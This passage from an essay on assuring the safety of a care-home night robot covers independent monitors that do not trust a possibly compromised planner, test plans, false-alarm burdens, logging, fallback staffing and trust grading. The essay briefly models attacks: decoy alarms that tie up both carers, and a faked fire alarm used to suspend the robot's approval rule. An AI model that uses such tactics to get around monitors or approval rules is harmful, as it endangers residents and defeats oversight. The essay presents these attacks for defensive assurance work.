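An attacker who can only trigger a stop may still be able to cause a fall, so the monitor should treat a stop as a request for the safest available response. To choose that response, the monitor needs data on what the robot is doing, and this can't come from the planner, which may be compromised. A force sensor on the arms and a switch on the bed latch, both wired directly to the monitor, could provide it. If the arms are carrying weight, the monitor lowers them, and the latch guarantees that the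 bed is still behind the resident.

A power cut needs a mechanical solution, such as brakes that hold the arms in place and a handle that a carer can use to lower them. The emergency button also has to work differently on this robot, cutting power to the wheels but starting a controlled lowering of the arms.

Testers can examine interrupted lifts more thoroughly than camera images, because there are far fewer possibilities. If a lift raises someone by 40 centimetres, the testers could interrupt it at eight heights, with five body weights and three ways of losing balance. Testing each of the 120 combinations ten times would take 1,200 trials. These would test the robot against an attacker better than 1,200 random interruptions, because they include moments that an attacker might pick. The tests would still use dummies, which don't panic or grab the bed rail.

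#### Detection with two carers on duty

Testers can check that the alarm at the nurses' station sounds when the robot goes silent by disconnecting the robot a hundred times. It is much harder to detect a robot that keeps reporting while somebody misuses it. A resident with dementia may not realise that the robot has behaved strangely, or may forget by morning, and staff may not believe her if she does report it. A lack of complaints is therefore even weaker evidence that nobody has misused the robot than it would be in an office.

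Software that looks for unusual behaviour could help, but the carers have little time for false alarms. With 40 residents and nine rounds, the robot makes 360 visits a night. If the software wrongly raised an alarm on 1% of visits, the carers would get between three and four false alarms a night, or about 1,300 a year. If a real attack happened once in five years, about one alarm in 6,600 would be genuine, and the carers would soon stop hurrying to respond.

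An attacker could also set off two false alarms at opposite ends of the building, occupying both carers while a resident lay on the floor elsewhere. The resident's alarm would reach the station on time, so the top claim would be true, but nobody would come. The best remedy is to spare the carers most of these alerts. After a doubtful reading, the robot could look again, or disable its arms until morning and continue its rounds. It would call a carer only if a resident might be in danger.

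After an incident, the home needs to find out what happened. The roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed that robots carry an event recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder, which they call an ethical black box. Winfield and other researchers have also planned mock accident investigations. In one invented case, a neighbour finds an older woman collapsed at home while her assistance robot, which should have called for help, wanders aimlessly. The recognition software might have made a mistake, the connection might have failed, or somebody might have interfered. Without records, an investigator could hardly tell which.

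According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, such logs should include the software and model versions, what the robot observed, the actions it proposed and carried out, who authorised them, and the timing. Comparing the proposed actions with those carried out is especially useful. If the arm network repeatedly proposed dangerous lifts that the monitor blocked, the record would be a strong warning even though nobody had been hurt. The recorder should accept entries from the monitor and let no program erase them. It will also hold pictures of people in bed, so the home has to restrict access and delete old recordings.

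A mock investigation could supply evidence for the detection claim. One team would secretly manipulate the robot during a drill, and another would try to work out from the records what had happened. Success would show that the records were good enough to reconstruct that attack, but not that anyone would have thought to check them outside a drill.

#### Recovery and upkeep

Recovery planning has to cover the home as well as the robot. The regulators at the Manchester workshop expected an assurance case to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and in this home the fallback is two carers doing the rounds with torches. If each visit takes two minutes, a round of 40 rooms takes 80 minutes of staff time. Hourly rounds would use two thirds of both carers' time, leaving too little for their other work. The home would need a plan for the first night without the robot, such as hourly visits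 to the ten residents most likely to fall and two rounds a night for everyone else. If staff have never practised the plan, managers will be tempted to switch a suspect robot back on.

The upkeep claim is the least certain, because it concerns flaws and attack tools that don't exist yet. An assurance case can at least limit the work that each change creates. New weights for the fall recogniser reopen the claim about detecting falls, and Hawkins and colleagues require repeating the deployment stage for every such update. The containment claim should be unaffected, because it never depended on the weights. A change to the kernel's configuration reopens the containment claim but should leave the claim about detecting falls unaffected. Events outside the home can also reopen a claim, such as researchers breaking into the same model of robot elsewhere.

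Someone has to keep the assurance case up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) notes that AMLAS offers no computer support for maintaining a case when the system or its requirements change, and presents a tool for doing so. Few care homes could write or update such a case alone. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest reference cases that others can adapt, so the robot's maker could write most of the case once and leave each home to add details of its building, staffing and residents.

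### Rules that sometimes have to give way

An outside assessor would need a way to judge a robot that makes its own decisions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing such a system into three layers and discusses certification for each. The lowest layer consists of reactions, such as adjusting the arms as a resident shifts her weight. The middle layer consists of explicit rules, such as never lifting without approval. The top layer consists of principles for situations the rules don't cover. The paper applies this framework in seven domains, including robot assistants in the home.

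The division suits the night robot because each layer calls for different evidence. Engineers can test the reactions physically and check the rules by proof, but the principles are harder to assure. If there is a fire and no carer answers, the robot should perhaps help a resident out of bed without approval. But an attacker who can fake a fire alarm could then suspend the approval rule, and every other exception added for safety creates a similar opening. The maker could allow the exception only when a wired smoke detector in the room confirms the alarm, or could decide that this robot never lifts without approval and leave evacuation to people. On present evidence, the second, simpler rule seems better.

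Fisher and colleagues argue that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit differs from one that speeds to avoid a crash. If a system follows readable rules, an event recorder can store the reason for each action. If it uses a learned network, the recorder can store only the input and output, so investigators could replay a bad decision but might never explain it.

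They found that most existing standards contain little about autonomy or uncertainty, and that nobody could yet turn written standards into specifications for checking tools. Their framework is a roadmap for regulators and researchers, and an assessor could not yet follow it as a procedure.

### Grading the night robot

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also proposes a scale from T0 to T5 for how well the evidence supports trusting a robot with a particular task. At T0, no claim has been substantiated. T1 covers narrow, predefined behaviour under constant human supervision, and T2 covers selected skills with a person ready to step in. At T3, the robot handles a whole task under validated conditions and asks for help in time. T4 requires it to deal with foreseeable failures without immediate human help, and T5 requires the evidence to be kept up to date as the robot and its surroundings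 change. A robot's grade can't exceed that of its weakest safety-critical aspect, and the same robot can have different grades for different tasks.

The hourly rounds could plausibly reach T3, because the route is known, stopping is usually safe, and the bedside mats and the silence alarm provide some protection if the robot fails. A robot that helps residents to stand at night without a carer present needs to meet T4, because both carers may be busy for ten minutes. The evidence for the lifting claim supports T1, or T2 at most. That evidence would be enough with a carer standing beside the bed, but not with two carers asleep on call.

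The scale gives no numerical thresholds, and its designers say it is not a certification scheme, so another assessor could reasonably grade the rounds at T2. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise the scale for not covering a robot's whole life, from research to continuous improvement. They are promoting their own framework, and the scale deals at length with updates and incidents, so the criticism seems somewhat harsh.

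On this evidence, the manager could let the robot make its rounds alone but should keep its arms disabled at night unless a carer is in the room. The home would save less staff time than hoped, because a carer would have to come for every lift. The robot would still reduce the strain on the carer's back, and the records of supervised lifts would gradually show how often the monitor had to intervene.
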